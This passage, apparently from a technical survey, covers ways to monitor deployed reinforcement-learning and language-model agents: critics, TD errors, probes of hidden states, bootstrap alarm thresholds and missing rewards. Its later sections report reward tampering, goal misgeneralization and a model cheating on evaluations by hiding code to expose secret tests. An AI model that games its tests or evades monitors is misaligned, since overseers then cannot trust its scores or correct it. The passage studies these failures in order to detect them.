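The uncertainty term has a problem of its own. Ameur and colleagues want it to measure epistemic uncertainty, meaning what the agent doesn't know, as opposed to noise that no amount of training would remove. For continuous quantities, their networks output numbers ν, α and β, which describe a belief about the mean and variance of the quantity they predict. They then take β/(α − 1) as the epistemic part. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which introduced the method, calls this quantity the noise and gives a different formula for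 lack of knowledge:

noise: β/(α − 1)  lack of knowledge: β/(ν(α − 1))

*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) uses the same two labels, so this is the standard usage.

The missing ν matters because it works like a count of the evidence about the mean. Suppose a busy hour that the agent knows well has a noise of 4 and ν = 100, while a new situation has a noise of 0.1 and ν = 1. By the standard formula, the lack of knowledge is 0.04 in the busy hour and 0.1 in the new situation. The formula that Ameur and colleagues use gives 4 and 0.1, which ranks them in the wrong order. Their experiments have continuous actions, so this formula probably supplied the uncertainty term. The signal rose after the simulated drift, and a noise estimate can be a useful alarm, but the experiment doesn't show that a lack of knowledge caused the warning.

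### One threshold for several signals

To set their alarm threshold, Greenberg and Mannor resample whole recorded episodes of rewards, a method called the bootstrap. An operator can extend it so that a monitor of four signals has the same overall false alarm rate as a monitor of one.

The operator records every signal during the same normal episodes and converts each to a common scale, for example the number of standard deviations from its mean. The operator then draws episodes at random, with replacement, to build an artificial normal run of, say, 50 episodes, applies all the tests to it, and records the highest score any signal reaches during the run. After repeating this several thousand times, the operator sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these highest scores. The "or" rule then has a false alarm rate of about 5 per cent per 50 episodes, however many signals and tests it includes.

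The method works because it keeps the signals from each episode together, so the threshold reflects how correlated they are. If four signals always rise and fall in step, the largest is the same as any one of them, and the threshold hardly changes. If they are independent, the threshold has to rise. For a single test on normally distributed scores, it would be 1.96 standard deviations in the first case and 2.49 in the second. The Bonferroni correction would set it at 2.50 in both cases, which loses sensitivity when signals are correlated, as the four information measures are.

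For an "and" rule, the computer records the smaller of the two scores at each test and takes the largest of these values over the run. An operator who cares more about one signal can divide the other signal's scores by a constant before the comparison, which gives the favoured signal a larger share of the permitted false alarms.

The bootstrap can only reproduce what the recordings contain. The HalfCheetah experiment had 14 normal episodes per agent, very few for estimating how high the largest of four signals will climb in 36 more episodes. A harmless disturbance that occurs once in a thousand trips will probably be missing from a few dozen recordings, and the monitor will raise a false alarm when it first happens.

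## Who has access to each signal

An operator who can read only one of four signals cannot use a joint threshold for all four. For example, a hospital that leases a delivery robot can count late deliveries, but the vendor may keep the value estimates private or may have deleted the critic that computes them after training.

A monitor can have roughly four levels of access. At the lowest, it receives only outcomes, such as the length of each trip and any recorded rewards. The second level gives it the interaction stream. The third adds what the agent computes while it works, such as value estimates, state estimates and planned actions. The highest adds the weights, the learned numbers that define the agent's networks, so the monitor can run the agent on any input and inspect every intermediate result.

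| Access | Monitors it permits |
|---|---|
| Outcomes only | Tests on rewards, returns and trip length |
| Interaction stream | Innovations from the monitor's own filter, learned dynamics models, DEXTER, edit distances, bipredictability; with rewards, a critic that the monitor fits itself |
| Internal outputs | The agent's own values, their changes and their spread; TD errors, if rewards are available; the agent's own state estimate; Sentinel's comparison of successive plans |
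| Weights | Distances between features inside the policy network, forecasts read from hidden states, values of situations that haven't occurred |

Each level of access normally includes the ones before it, but rewards are an exception. A vendor may have all the weights without knowing whether yesterday's parcels arrived. Conversely, *The Informational Cost of Agency* notes that outsiders often cannot obtain internal diagnostics for systems that other companies built.

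### Critics that training leaves behind

Some deployed agents have no internal value estimates to monitor. Actor-critic methods such as PPO, which trained some of the HalfCheetah agents, use two networks, an actor (the policy) and a critic (which estimates value). Training compares the results of the actor's actions with the critic's estimates and adjusts the actor to favor actions that turned out better than expected. After training, the actor can choose actions without the critic, so a developer may ship only the actor.

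If the developer kept a copy of the critic, the operator can ask for it, but the critic may need inputs that exist only in training. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) trains an agent to cope with damaged thrusters. Its critic receives the true extent of the damage from the simulator, which makes training less noisy, while its actor receives only ordinary observations. In use, nobody knows the true extent of the damage, which is what a monitor would be meant to detect.

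*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) similarly shows the critic the reference answer while a language model learns to solve mathematical problems. Training rewards rose faster, but performance on separate test problems peaked earlier, a sign of overfitting. Such a critic can't assess problems that have no known answer.

A developer can avoid this by withdrawing the extra inputs during training. One variant in *Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (2026) tests how much training depends on a simulator's map of the storage site. The critics start with the map and gradually lose access to it, while the actor receives only measurements from the wells throughout. A critic that has learned to work without the map should also be able to run at a real site.

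Many language models never had a critic. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which its developers used to train DeepSeek-R1, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, has the model write several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If one answer in four is correct and earns a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer scores +1.73 and each of the others scores −0.58. The group's mean replaces the critic's forecast. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) places GRPO in a wider family of methods that replace the critic with averages over sampled answers.

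One reason to drop the critic is the computing resources it needs, since it is typically as large as the model it helps train, according to *PVPO* (2025). Another is that researchers have no established way to train a good critic from a language model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

An operator could use the group average, which estimates the value at the start of a task by averaging the results of several runs. If the agent solves the task half the time, an estimate from eight runs has a standard error of 18 percentage points. The method requires someone to score the results and a task that can be restarted, and it provides no forecast for the later steps of a particular run.

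Robots trained by imitation have no critic either. But another part of Agia's dissertation studies robot skills that do have Q-functions, and tests whether the product of those Q-functions approximates the probability that a whole sequence of skills succeeds.

Agents that plan while they work usually keep more. They use a world model to imagine the results of different action sequences, and because the imagined future stops before the task is finished, many of them use a critic to judge where it stops. The operator can then monitor both prediction errors and values without training anything. (Some planners measure the distance to a goal instead and have no critic.)

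Access to an accurate state estimate doesn't guarantee that the agent can use it. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares several world models on the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. In the four versions that trained properly, a simple formula could recover the true state from the model's internal numbers with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90, but the success rate ranged from 49 to 93 per cent.

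### Forecasts from hidden states

When a language model has no critic, researchers have tried to predict success from its hidden states, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They label recorded hidden states with the eventual result and train a small classifier, called a probe, on them. This requires access to the model's weights or a vendor willing to export the hidden states.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, read the model's hidden states after it received a question but before it started writing the answer. The forecast is therefore comparable to the value at the start of an episode. The table gives their results on mathematics for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with adjustable reasoning effort. They counted a question as solved if the majority of five answers was correct. The last three columns are separation scores, where 0.5 is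 no better than guessing.

| Reasoning effort | Questions solved | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Question length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

As the model reasoned longer and solved more questions, the linear probe got worse. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information is still there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, since the neural-network probe did better at high effort. But the neural-network probe's dip at medium effort makes that explanation less convincing. The result may also be harder to predict when more of the work is still to come.

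On programming tasks, the linear probe scored 0.91 for a small model that solved only 14 per cent of them. But a classifier that used only the words in the question scored 0.86, so the probe's forecast may mostly reflect the difficulty of the question.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses two programming tasks to show that this is a serious problem for monitoring. An agent attempts each task ten times, solving the first task nine times and the second task once. A predictor gives every run of the first task a 10 per cent chance of failure and every run of the second a 90 per cent chance. Although the predictor uses no information from the runs themselves, its separation score over all 20 runs is 0.90. Within either task, the score is 0.5.

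In terms of values, this predictor has V(s₀), the forecast at the start, and never updates it. That is enough to decide which tasks to give the agent. But an alarm has to detect when a run is going worse than its forecast, which TD errors measure. If researchers pool runs from many tasks, the score depends mostly on the starting forecast. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93 per cent of the comparisons behind the pooled score were between runs of different tasks or different models.

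They therefore compared successes and failures of the same model on the same task. For hidden-state probes, they used two models that had each attempted 500 tasks ten times. Only 203 tasks for one model and 174 for the other had both successes and failures and could be used. Early in a run, the probes and the other monitors they tested scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Scores improved later in the run and were better for weaker agents. In simulations with a fixed amount of computation, stopping runs early helped only when the score within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

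Those thresholds apply when the goal is to save computing time. Preventing an expensive accident justifies more false alarms, but even then a score of 0.55 is of little help.

Hidden states look more useful for state estimates. *Claim Laundering* (2026) trains probes to tell whether an agent's last step took effect, for example whether tapping a button on a phone did anything. The probes scored between 0.77 and 1.00 across several tasks. The perfect scores came from tasks where the text made the answer obvious, so the phone results are more informative. On the phone tasks, the probes scored 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the text. A probe trained on just ten labelled phone episodes did better than the model's own final score.

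The paper also shows how access limits this approach. One of the models, Jev, runs on its vendor's servers, so outsiders can't read its hidden states and have to rely on its outputs. When the record listed the step as successful, whether or not it was, those outputs scored 0.68 on phones and 0.52 in an online shopping task.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) builds a full state estimate. Its agents move around a grid that contains a key and a door. Separate probes give probabilities for the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The method multiplies these probabilities, removes impossible combinations and rescales the rest so they add up to 1.

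Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 that the agent has the key and 0.6 that the door is open, and that the door can't be open unless the agent has the key. The impossible combination, an open door and no key, has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Removing it leaves 0.88, so the probability that the agent has the key and the door is open is 0.48/0.88, or 55 per cent. The paper also uses the model's direct answers about what it believes, which require no access to hidden states. These answers come from separate runs of the model, so they may differ from whatever guided the agent's actions.

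### When nobody scores the work

Rewards can also become unavailable after training. A simulator has access to a running robot's exact speed and can use it to compute a reward at every step, but a real robot would need extra equipment to measure that speed. A human rater may score thousands of answers during development and none afterwards. Other rewards arrive too late, for example when a patient complains a week later about a missing parcel.

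Some deployments do have rewards. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, cite recommendation systems that record what users engage with, ride-sharing platforms that count completed rides, and coding assistants that record which suggestions programmers accept. One such assistant, Cursor Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers use the acceptances to update it every 1.5 to 2 hours.

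Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent with access to such rewards should keep learning. If developers follow that advice, agents will increasingly keep learning in the deployments where rewards are easiest to monitor, and the reference data for those agents will soon go out of date. Developers still have reasons to freeze an agent. The engineers who built Lyft's ride-matching system, which learns in use, wrote that it is difficult to trust an algorithm that can update itself, and they tested theirs extensively before releasing it worldwide.

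*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes mathematically the many cases in which an agent sees its reward only some of the time. It divides the agent's surroundings into two parts: the environment, which has the usual states, actions and reward r^E, and a second process that determines whether the agent sees that reward. The paper calls this second process the monitor, but "scorer" is a less confusing name because the process doesn't raise alarms.

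The scorer has its own state, such as whether the owner is at home, and its own actions, such as asking for a score. It may charge for them through a reward of its own, r^M. What the agent sees is

r̂ = r^E or ⊥

where ⊥ means "no score". (In the original version, a visible score could also be wrong.) The agent's goal is still to maximise the discounted sum of r^E + r^M, including the rewards it can't see. If a household robot spills water while the owner is out, the spill is just as bad as if the owner had been watching.

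Monitoring software can easily mistake a missing reward for a reward of zero. The delivery robot earns −1 per step. If the software records zero for each missing reward, a 17-step trip on worn wheels with half its rewards missing adds up to −8.5, which looks better than a normal trip.

Ignoring unscored work is risky too. Suppose the hospital scores deliveries only during the day, when 95 per cent are on time, and three in ten deliveries are at night. The overall share on time could be anything from 66.5 to 96.5 per cent. Scoring a random sample of night deliveries would narrow that range, but another month of daytime scores wouldn't.

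Later work looks at what agents should do when rewards are missing. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can press a button to turn scoring on, but it is penalized while scoring stays on. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) consider rewards that the agent can never observe, and have it assume the worst possible value for them. In their example, one path leads to gold, another to a snake, and the result of a third is always hidden. The agent takes the gold and avoids the third path, even though it might lead to greater treasure.

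This caution makes sense for an agent that can choose another path. But a monitor that counted every unscored night delivery as late would report 66.5 per cent on time even if the robot worked perfectly, and would probably never stop raising alarms.

### Building the missing signal from logs

An outsider with recordings can often build a substitute for the missing signal. The reward is the easiest to replace if the operator knows the reward rule and can see what it depends on. For example, anyone who watches the delivery robot can count its steps.

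If the rule is unknown, the operator can train a reward model on the steps that have scores and use it to predict the missing ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, studied how well this works for training an agent, not for monitoring one. Their simulated robot looks after eight plants in a room of 100 squares. It gets +1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. Home owners can't score every watering, and a moisture sensor for every plant would be expensive.

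In the first test, the robot could ask for a score, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. With a reward model, it soon learned to water properly without asking. When missing scores counted as zero, it never stopped asking.

In the second test, the robot received scores only in the left half of the room. The reward model was just as accurate in the right half, where the plants were of the same kind. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti on the right, and the robot lost 1 point for each one it watered. It had never seen a score for a cactus and watered the cacti about as often as the other plants. The reward model's average squared error was over two billion times larger on unscored steps than on scored ones, a ratio this large because the error on scored steps was almost zero. A monitor that used this model would probably have rated the robot's work as excellent while the robot ruined the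 cacti.

#### Fitting a critic

A critic takes a little more work, but it requires only recorded states, the rewards and some computing time:

1. Record each step of many normal trips as a state, a reward and a next state, and mark where each trip ends.
2. Start with V(s) = 0 for every state.
3. For each recorded step, calculate the target y = r + γV(s′), with V(s′) = 0 if the trip has ended.
4. Fit a new V that predicts y from s, and return to step 3 until V stops changing.
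5. Freeze V, calculate TD errors on normal trips left out of the fitting, and set the alarm threshold from them.

Each round extends the forecast by one step. In the corridor, the estimate for cell 10 is −1 after the first round, −10 after the tenth and −11.1 after the twentieth. Step 5 needs separate trips because a network may partly memorise the trips used for fitting, which makes its errors on them too small.

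A simple task doesn't need much data. With 100 trips, or about 1,100 steps, the standard error of V(10) is 0.11. The resulting bias in the mean TD error within any cell is about 0.03, which is small compared with the shift of −0.33 that worn wheels cause. A task with camera images would need far more data.

The fitted critic estimates the value of the policy that produced the recordings, so the operator doesn't need to know how that policy works. If the vendor updates the policy without telling anyone, the critic becomes outdated. If a recording stops in the middle of a trip and the software treats the cut as an arrival, the critic learns an estimate that leaves out the rest of the trip.

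An outsider usually has access to observations instead of states. If the latest observation leaves out something relevant, such as a robot's speed, the operator can give the critic the last several observations.

Fitting a critic also lets the operator choose what it predicts. The vendor's reward rule may omit people in the corridor, but the operator can define a penalty for driving close to them and fit a critic to that penalty. Such a critic is much like one of White's general value functions.

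The main weakness is the same as with the cacti. Suppose the recorded trips never began more than ten cells from the dock, and the fitted network outputs −11.1 for every greater distance. The operator then moves the parcels to cell 15. The value doesn't change until the robot reaches cell 10, so every step before then has a TD error of −1. On average, those five cells take 5.6 steps, and the TD errors for the whole trip add up to −5.6. Worn wheels give the same average on a ten-cell trip, so this total doesn't distinguish the longer trip from a fault.

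The operator can look for such gaps by fitting several critics and checking where they disagree. Mohammedalamen and Bowling similarly used 500 reward models, and had the robot plan for the less favourable predictions. The robot then watered one kind of unfamiliar plant a fifth as often as before, while still watering the ordinary plants. But it didn't completely stop watering the unfamiliar kind, and the models could all be wrong in the same way.

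#### Fitting a dynamics model

A dynamics model needs only observations and actions, so an outsider can fit one without rewards. As with the critic, the outsider can set its alarm threshold using separate trips. In the original corridor, fitting the model means estimating the proportion of steps on which the robot moves. After 1,100 steps, the standard error of that proportion is about 1 percentage point.

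The recordings have to cover actions as well as places. A robot with a frozen policy that always drives forward provides no data on waiting. If engineers later compress the policy and the robot starts to wait, the fitted model may still predict that it will move 0.9 cells. For the smoother robot with the Kalman filter, the resulting innovation would be about three standard deviations. The monitor would raise an alarm about a fault that a correct filter misses, but the alarm would seem to indicate a problem with the wheels.

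The vendor can avoid many of these gaps because it can run millions of simulated episodes, start the robot anywhere and command it to wait. Its critic and model should therefore cover situations that a hospital may not record in years. The outsider's versions describe the actual building and robot, and may be almost as good as the vendor's for a repetitive task with a known reward. The vendor's critic is worth asking for when the task is varied and accidents are rare.

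### What access costs

Outcomes are the least sensitive signal to share, although someone has to collect them. The interaction stream can be very sensitive because it may include a robot's camera footage of patients and staff, or whatever users type to a language-model agent. The operator can reduce the risk of exposing this data by running the outsider's monitor on its own computers and sending out only the alarms.

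A value estimate is a single number per step, so it takes little bandwidth to transmit, but producing it may take a lot of memory and computation. If a language model's critic is as large as the model itself, running both takes about twice the memory. Running the critic less often saves computing time. The nine-step check on the delivery robot needs the critic only once every nine steps, because the values in between cancel and the monitor can reuse the value from the previous check.

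Vendors have more to lose from sharing access. A competitor could use detailed outputs to train an imitation of the agent, and anyone with the weights can copy it directly. An attacker could also use the weights to calculate inputs that mislead the policy, like the altered images in the Atari tests. The vendor can't take the weights back once they have left the company.

A probe is small enough to allow a compromise. The vendor can release hidden states from a limited number of labelled episodes, and the outsider can train a probe on them and send it back. The vendor then runs the probe and returns one number per step. The outsider gets a signal from inside the agent without the weights, provided the vendor reports the numbers honestly.

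## Whether a signal can be believed when the agent is at fault

Even an honest vendor can pass on a wrong number, because the agent that computes it may be the part that has failed. A monitor is of little use if it fails along with the system it monitors. The agent's value and state estimates depend on the same sensors as its actions, and often on the same network weights, so they may look normal even when the agent is failing.

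How much this matters depends on how often the agent and its monitor fail together. Suppose a delivery robot fails on one trip in 100, and its monitor misses 1 per cent of those failures for unrelated reasons. In 10,000 trips, one failure then goes unnoticed. If one failure in ten has a cause that also disables the monitor, about 11 go unnoticed. A better threshold could help detect at most one of those 11, because the other ten come from the shared cause.

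### Wheels that spin in place

Suppose the delivery robot's only position sensor counts wheel turns, and each turn stands for one cell. Normally the wheels turn and the robot moves on nine steps in ten. If the floor is wet ten cells from the dock, the wheels still turn on nine steps in ten there, but the robot doesn't move.

The count falls from 10 to 0 in 11.1 steps on average, as it does on a good trip. The state estimate follows the count, and the innovations average zero because the filter expects the count to fall by 0.9 per step, which it does on average. The value rises from −11.1 to 0, and the TD errors also average zero because the count shows the usual mix of moves and stalls. The only sign of the fault is that nobody receives the parcels.

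This shows up in the rewards only if something other than the counter determines when the trip is over. If the reward program uses the counter, it ends the trip at zero and records a normal return of about −11. With a contact switch at the dock, the trip continues at −1 per step, and the check on trip length raises the alarm at step 15. The nine-step check on TD errors raises it at step 18. The value monitor is thus three steps slower here, although it was about three steps faster on worn wheels. It also depends on the switch, because nothing else shows that the trip is still going on.

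A monitor outside the agent can have the same weakness. The monitor in *The Informational Cost of Agency* works on copies of the agent's observations and actions. When the wheels spin, those copies look the same as they would on any other trip, so bipredictability would not change.

But a shared sensor doesn't always hide a fault, as the TD errors from the jammed range sensor showed. A fault stays hidden only if the false readings resemble normal ones. An operator can check each sensor for failures that would look like a good trip. These include a faulty wheel counter but not a camera that goes black.

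### What the agent and its critic share

In many agents, the policy and the critic are two outputs of one network. Hilton and colleagues inspected such a network in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). It plays CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must get past saws and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the value is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level. Hilton and colleagues traced the value estimates back to the objects on the screen that raised or lowered them.

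They found mistakes by looking for steps that turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. In one case, the value jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network misidentified a curved shape in the background as a coin. In another, the value dropped from 94 to 85 per cent because it misidentified the agent as a saw. Neither mistake lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour, so an alarm at either moment would have been false.

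Hilton and colleagues then edited the network's weights to make it partly blind to saws. After the edit, the agent lost 12.76 per cent of levels to saws, up from 0.37 per cent. The unedited agent lost 32.20 per cent of levels to saws when they were invisible, so the blindness was far from complete. The network computes its value estimate from the same features as its actions, so after the edit the estimate presumably fell less when a saw came near.

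They also trained an agent on only 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained. The network also relied on irrelevant objects in the background. The agent finished over 99.9 per cent of the training levels but fewer than two-thirds of new ones. A smoothly rising value estimate therefore does not prove that the critic has learned the task.

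Some newer results are more favourable to internal signals. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests monitors that read a policy's activations, the numbers its layers compute to produce an action. One of the policies, π0.5, turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. A monitor of its raw activations caught 95 per cent of 77 failures and raised false alarms on 6 per cent of 88 successful runs. A second monitor, which read features with a known meaning, caught 99 per cent of the failures and raised false alarms on 3 per cent of the successful runs.

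So a failing network can still contain clear evidence of its failure. However, the second monitor's median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, and the median alarm using the raw activations came 25 steps after. For OpenVLA, another robot policy in the tests, about two-thirds of the frames in failed runs came after the failure had begun. The monitors may mostly have recognised mistakes that the camera already showed, which is easier than predicting them.

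### A competent agent with the wrong goal

An agent can also fail without any part of it breaking down. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study agents that keep their skills in new conditions but use them to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

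The critic had learned something similar. Langosco and colleagues compared the values it gave to 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

A value monitor would therefore show a level going well while the agent left the coin behind. Even the TD error would hardly react. No reward arrives before the coin, and the discount factor was 0.999, so an agent that stands at the wall with a constant value V has a TD error of

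δ = 0 + 0.999 V − V = −0.001 V

per step. After 100 steps, these errors add up to only a tenth of the value. The clear evidence comes when the level ends without a reward.

The policy and the critic learned slightly different goals, although they shared most of their network. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable. The value peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. They conclude that the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

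The experiment shows that the policy and the critic disagree, but it doesn't establish why. Langosco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different inductive biases, meaning that the two tend to learn different things from the same experience. They didn't vary those biases to test this. The critic was also never trained beyond the wall, so its lower values there may be poor guesses. They also suggest that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values, but they ran no experiment to test this.

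Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. But to prevent the problem this way, developers have to think of the right variation in advance.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied wrong goals on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Most were trained on one object and then on another. They then tested which object each agent chose from each of 276 pairs, and used some of those choices to fit a score for each object. For 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often. After training on a second object, the agents' preferences still reflected the first.

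Monitors that look for erratic behaviour, such as Sentinel's comparison of successive plans, can miss an agent with a wrong but stable goal, because it can behave consistently all the way to the wrong object. This regularity may also let developers predict such failures from the training history. Brown and Young built a model that does this with good accuracy in their mazes, which are far simpler than a hospital corridor.

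### Critics in unfamiliar states

Critics also make errors unrelated to goals, such as overestimation. Many training methods use the estimated value of the action that looks best in the next state, and that estimate is often too high. Suppose two actions are both worth −11.1, and the critic's estimate of each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is 1 too high three times in four and 1 too low otherwise, so it is 0.5 too high on average, even though each estimate's error averages zero.

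Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) showed in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that agents with a separate policy network also overestimate value. For two simulated legged robots, the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average return from 1,000 episodes. They greatly reduced this bias by training two critics and using the lower estimate.

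A monitor can work despite a steady bias, because its reference data contain the same bias. Errors in unfamiliar states are more dangerous. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call them extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). In one experiment, they trained two agents on identical data from a simulated one-legged robot, but only one agent chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged.

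The difference comes from whether the critic's errors get corrected. If a learning agent's critic overrates an untried action, the agent tries it, and the disappointing result lowers the estimate. An agent that learns from fixed recordings never gets that result. Similarly, nothing that happens during use can correct a frozen critic.

These experiments are eight years old, but the problem remains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still warns that one overrated action in a fixed data set can distort the estimates for all the states that lead to it. *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026) gives an example from simulated cancer treatment. A policy had learned to cure the tumour by imitating a teacher, but after further training by reinforcement learning it gave a permanent low dose that controlled the tumour without curing it. In 96 per cent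 of the states along the teacher's route to a cure, the critic gave the policy's own dose a higher value than the teacher's.

In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) used a frozen critic to search for better robot designs. In early experiments, an unrestricted search often found designs that had high predicted returns but whose real performance collapsed. When the search was penalized for moving far from a known design, the same critic led to real improvements. Its estimates were unreliable only for designs far from familiar ones.

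Ordinary faults such as wear and dirt should mislead a critic less often than the unrestricted search did, because they don't steer towards the critic's mistakes as the search does. But training also pushes a policy towards whatever its critic overrates, so an agent's own critic may be worst at evaluating faults in the agent's learned behaviour.

Disagreement between critics may give some warning. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) compares the disagreement between two critics with their actual error. The experimenters altered the first action in 128 recorded situations by six different amounts and measured the true return over 64 runs each time. They report a rank correlation of 0.943 between disagreement and error on one task. Two rankings of six items have this correlation when they differ only by one swapped neighbouring pair, so the figure probably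 compares only the averages for the six amounts.

The critic's design also affects how accurate its estimates are. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two critics for language models that solve mathematical problems. One outputs a number directly, while the other generates text to reach its estimate. The second was only modestly better on familiar problems, but its squared error was less than half the first's on a set of harder competition problems.

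### When the reward is wrong

Rewards may also be unreliable. Greenberg and Mannor describe their reward test as "entirely external to the agent", but it relies on the recorded rewards being correct. If the contact switch at the dock sticks closed, every trip seems to end after one step with a return of −1. Their standard test would miss this fault because it detects only lower rewards. They point out that an operator can easily extend it to detect changes in either direction, which would catch the fault.

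The agent may also cause the false reading. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt and colleagues distinguish an agent that changes the program that computes its reward from one that gives the program false information. The delivery robot would be giving false information if it learned to press the contact switch and leave the parcels in the corridor.

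Freezing an agent doesn't solve this problem, because it can still repeat tricks it learned in training, and a capable language model can find new ones in the middle of a task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw this in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software.

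METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The result depends almost entirely on how one scores the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
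| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

All three estimates come from the same tests, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. A monitor that recorded only the scores would have shown excellent performance.

A critic that learns from such scores reproduces their error. Suppose the robot learned during training to set off the dock's arrival signal from four cells away and leave the parcels there. The trip then ends after six cells, and the critic learns V(10) = −6/0.9 = −6.7. The actual returns also average −6.7 and the TD errors average zero, so the numbers are consistent even though no parcel reaches the dock.

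### A second critic or a second sensor

The monitor can use a critic that doesn't belong to the agent, such as one the operator fits to recorded trips, but this protects only against faults in the parts the two don't share. Separate weights protect against errors like the one Hilton and colleagues created by editing the network. They don't help with the spinning wheels if the new critic reads the same wheel counter, or with the false arrival signal if it learns from the same rewards.

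In their overestimation study, Fujimoto and colleagues note that the two critics they train side by side are not entirely independent, because they learn from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates.

*ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) describes a critic trained entirely separately from the policy it judges. All three researchers work for Chef Robotics, whose two-armed robot assembles sandwiches from six ingredients. The critic outputs a smooth estimate of progress and a separate probability that something is going wrong. In one run, when the robot skipped the lettuce after a disturbance, the failure probability rose to 1.00 but the progress estimate barely changed. The researchers had trained the progress estimate on targets that change by at most 1 per cent between frames, so it could hardly react to a sudden mistake.

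Adding recordings of human operators taking over from the robot greatly improved the failure signal. The share of mistakes it flagged before the operator reacted rose from 35 to 95 per cent, with a median lead of 2.4 seconds. The false alarm rate was 5 per cent per frame. At two frames per second, that is about seven false frames in a typical 73-second run, although an alert had to last for more than one frame to count. The signal also lags the true failure by several seconds, so even when it comes before the operator reacts, it may be too late to save the run. Because the critic relies on camera images, a dirty lens could mislead both it and the robot.

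*CaPtain* (2026) uses a critic with different inputs, read directly from the simulator's physical state. The agent is a language model that controls a robot by writing code. Among runs with the same starting state, the critic ranked a successful run above a failed one about 90 per cent of the time, and its probabilities were accurate to within 0.6 percentage points on average.

The paper also explains that the critic doesn't use the model's hidden states because a simple formula could recover from them how many requests the model had already made. Before the robot had grasped anything, counts of the agent's own actions raised the critic's ranking score from 0.77 to 0.86, but mainly because the counts tracked elapsed time. This is a problem for training because the critic then penalizes harmless actions for the passing of time. Long runs are a useful sign of trouble for a monitor, but an operator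 can detect them with a clock.

Outside a simulator, nobody can read the true state, so using a different input requires another sensor. A range sensor would reveal the spinning wheels within a step or two, because its innovations (the differences between its actual and predicted readings) would no longer average zero. The contact switch is cheaper but reacts only at the end of the trip.

Another reason to keep a monitor separate from the agent is that training an agent against a monitor of its internals can make that monitor less informative. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI refrains from training against the model's written reasoning.

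### Comparing the forecast with the result

An operator can also test the critic itself. The monitor stores the forecast V(s₀) at the start of each trip and subtracts it from the return at the end. If the wheels are sound and the critic is accurate, the difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.11. Over 25 trips from cell 10, the standard error of the average is 1.11/√25 = 0.22, so a lasting error of more than 0.67 would exceed three standard errors. If the critic discounts future rewards, the operator has to discount the return in the same way.

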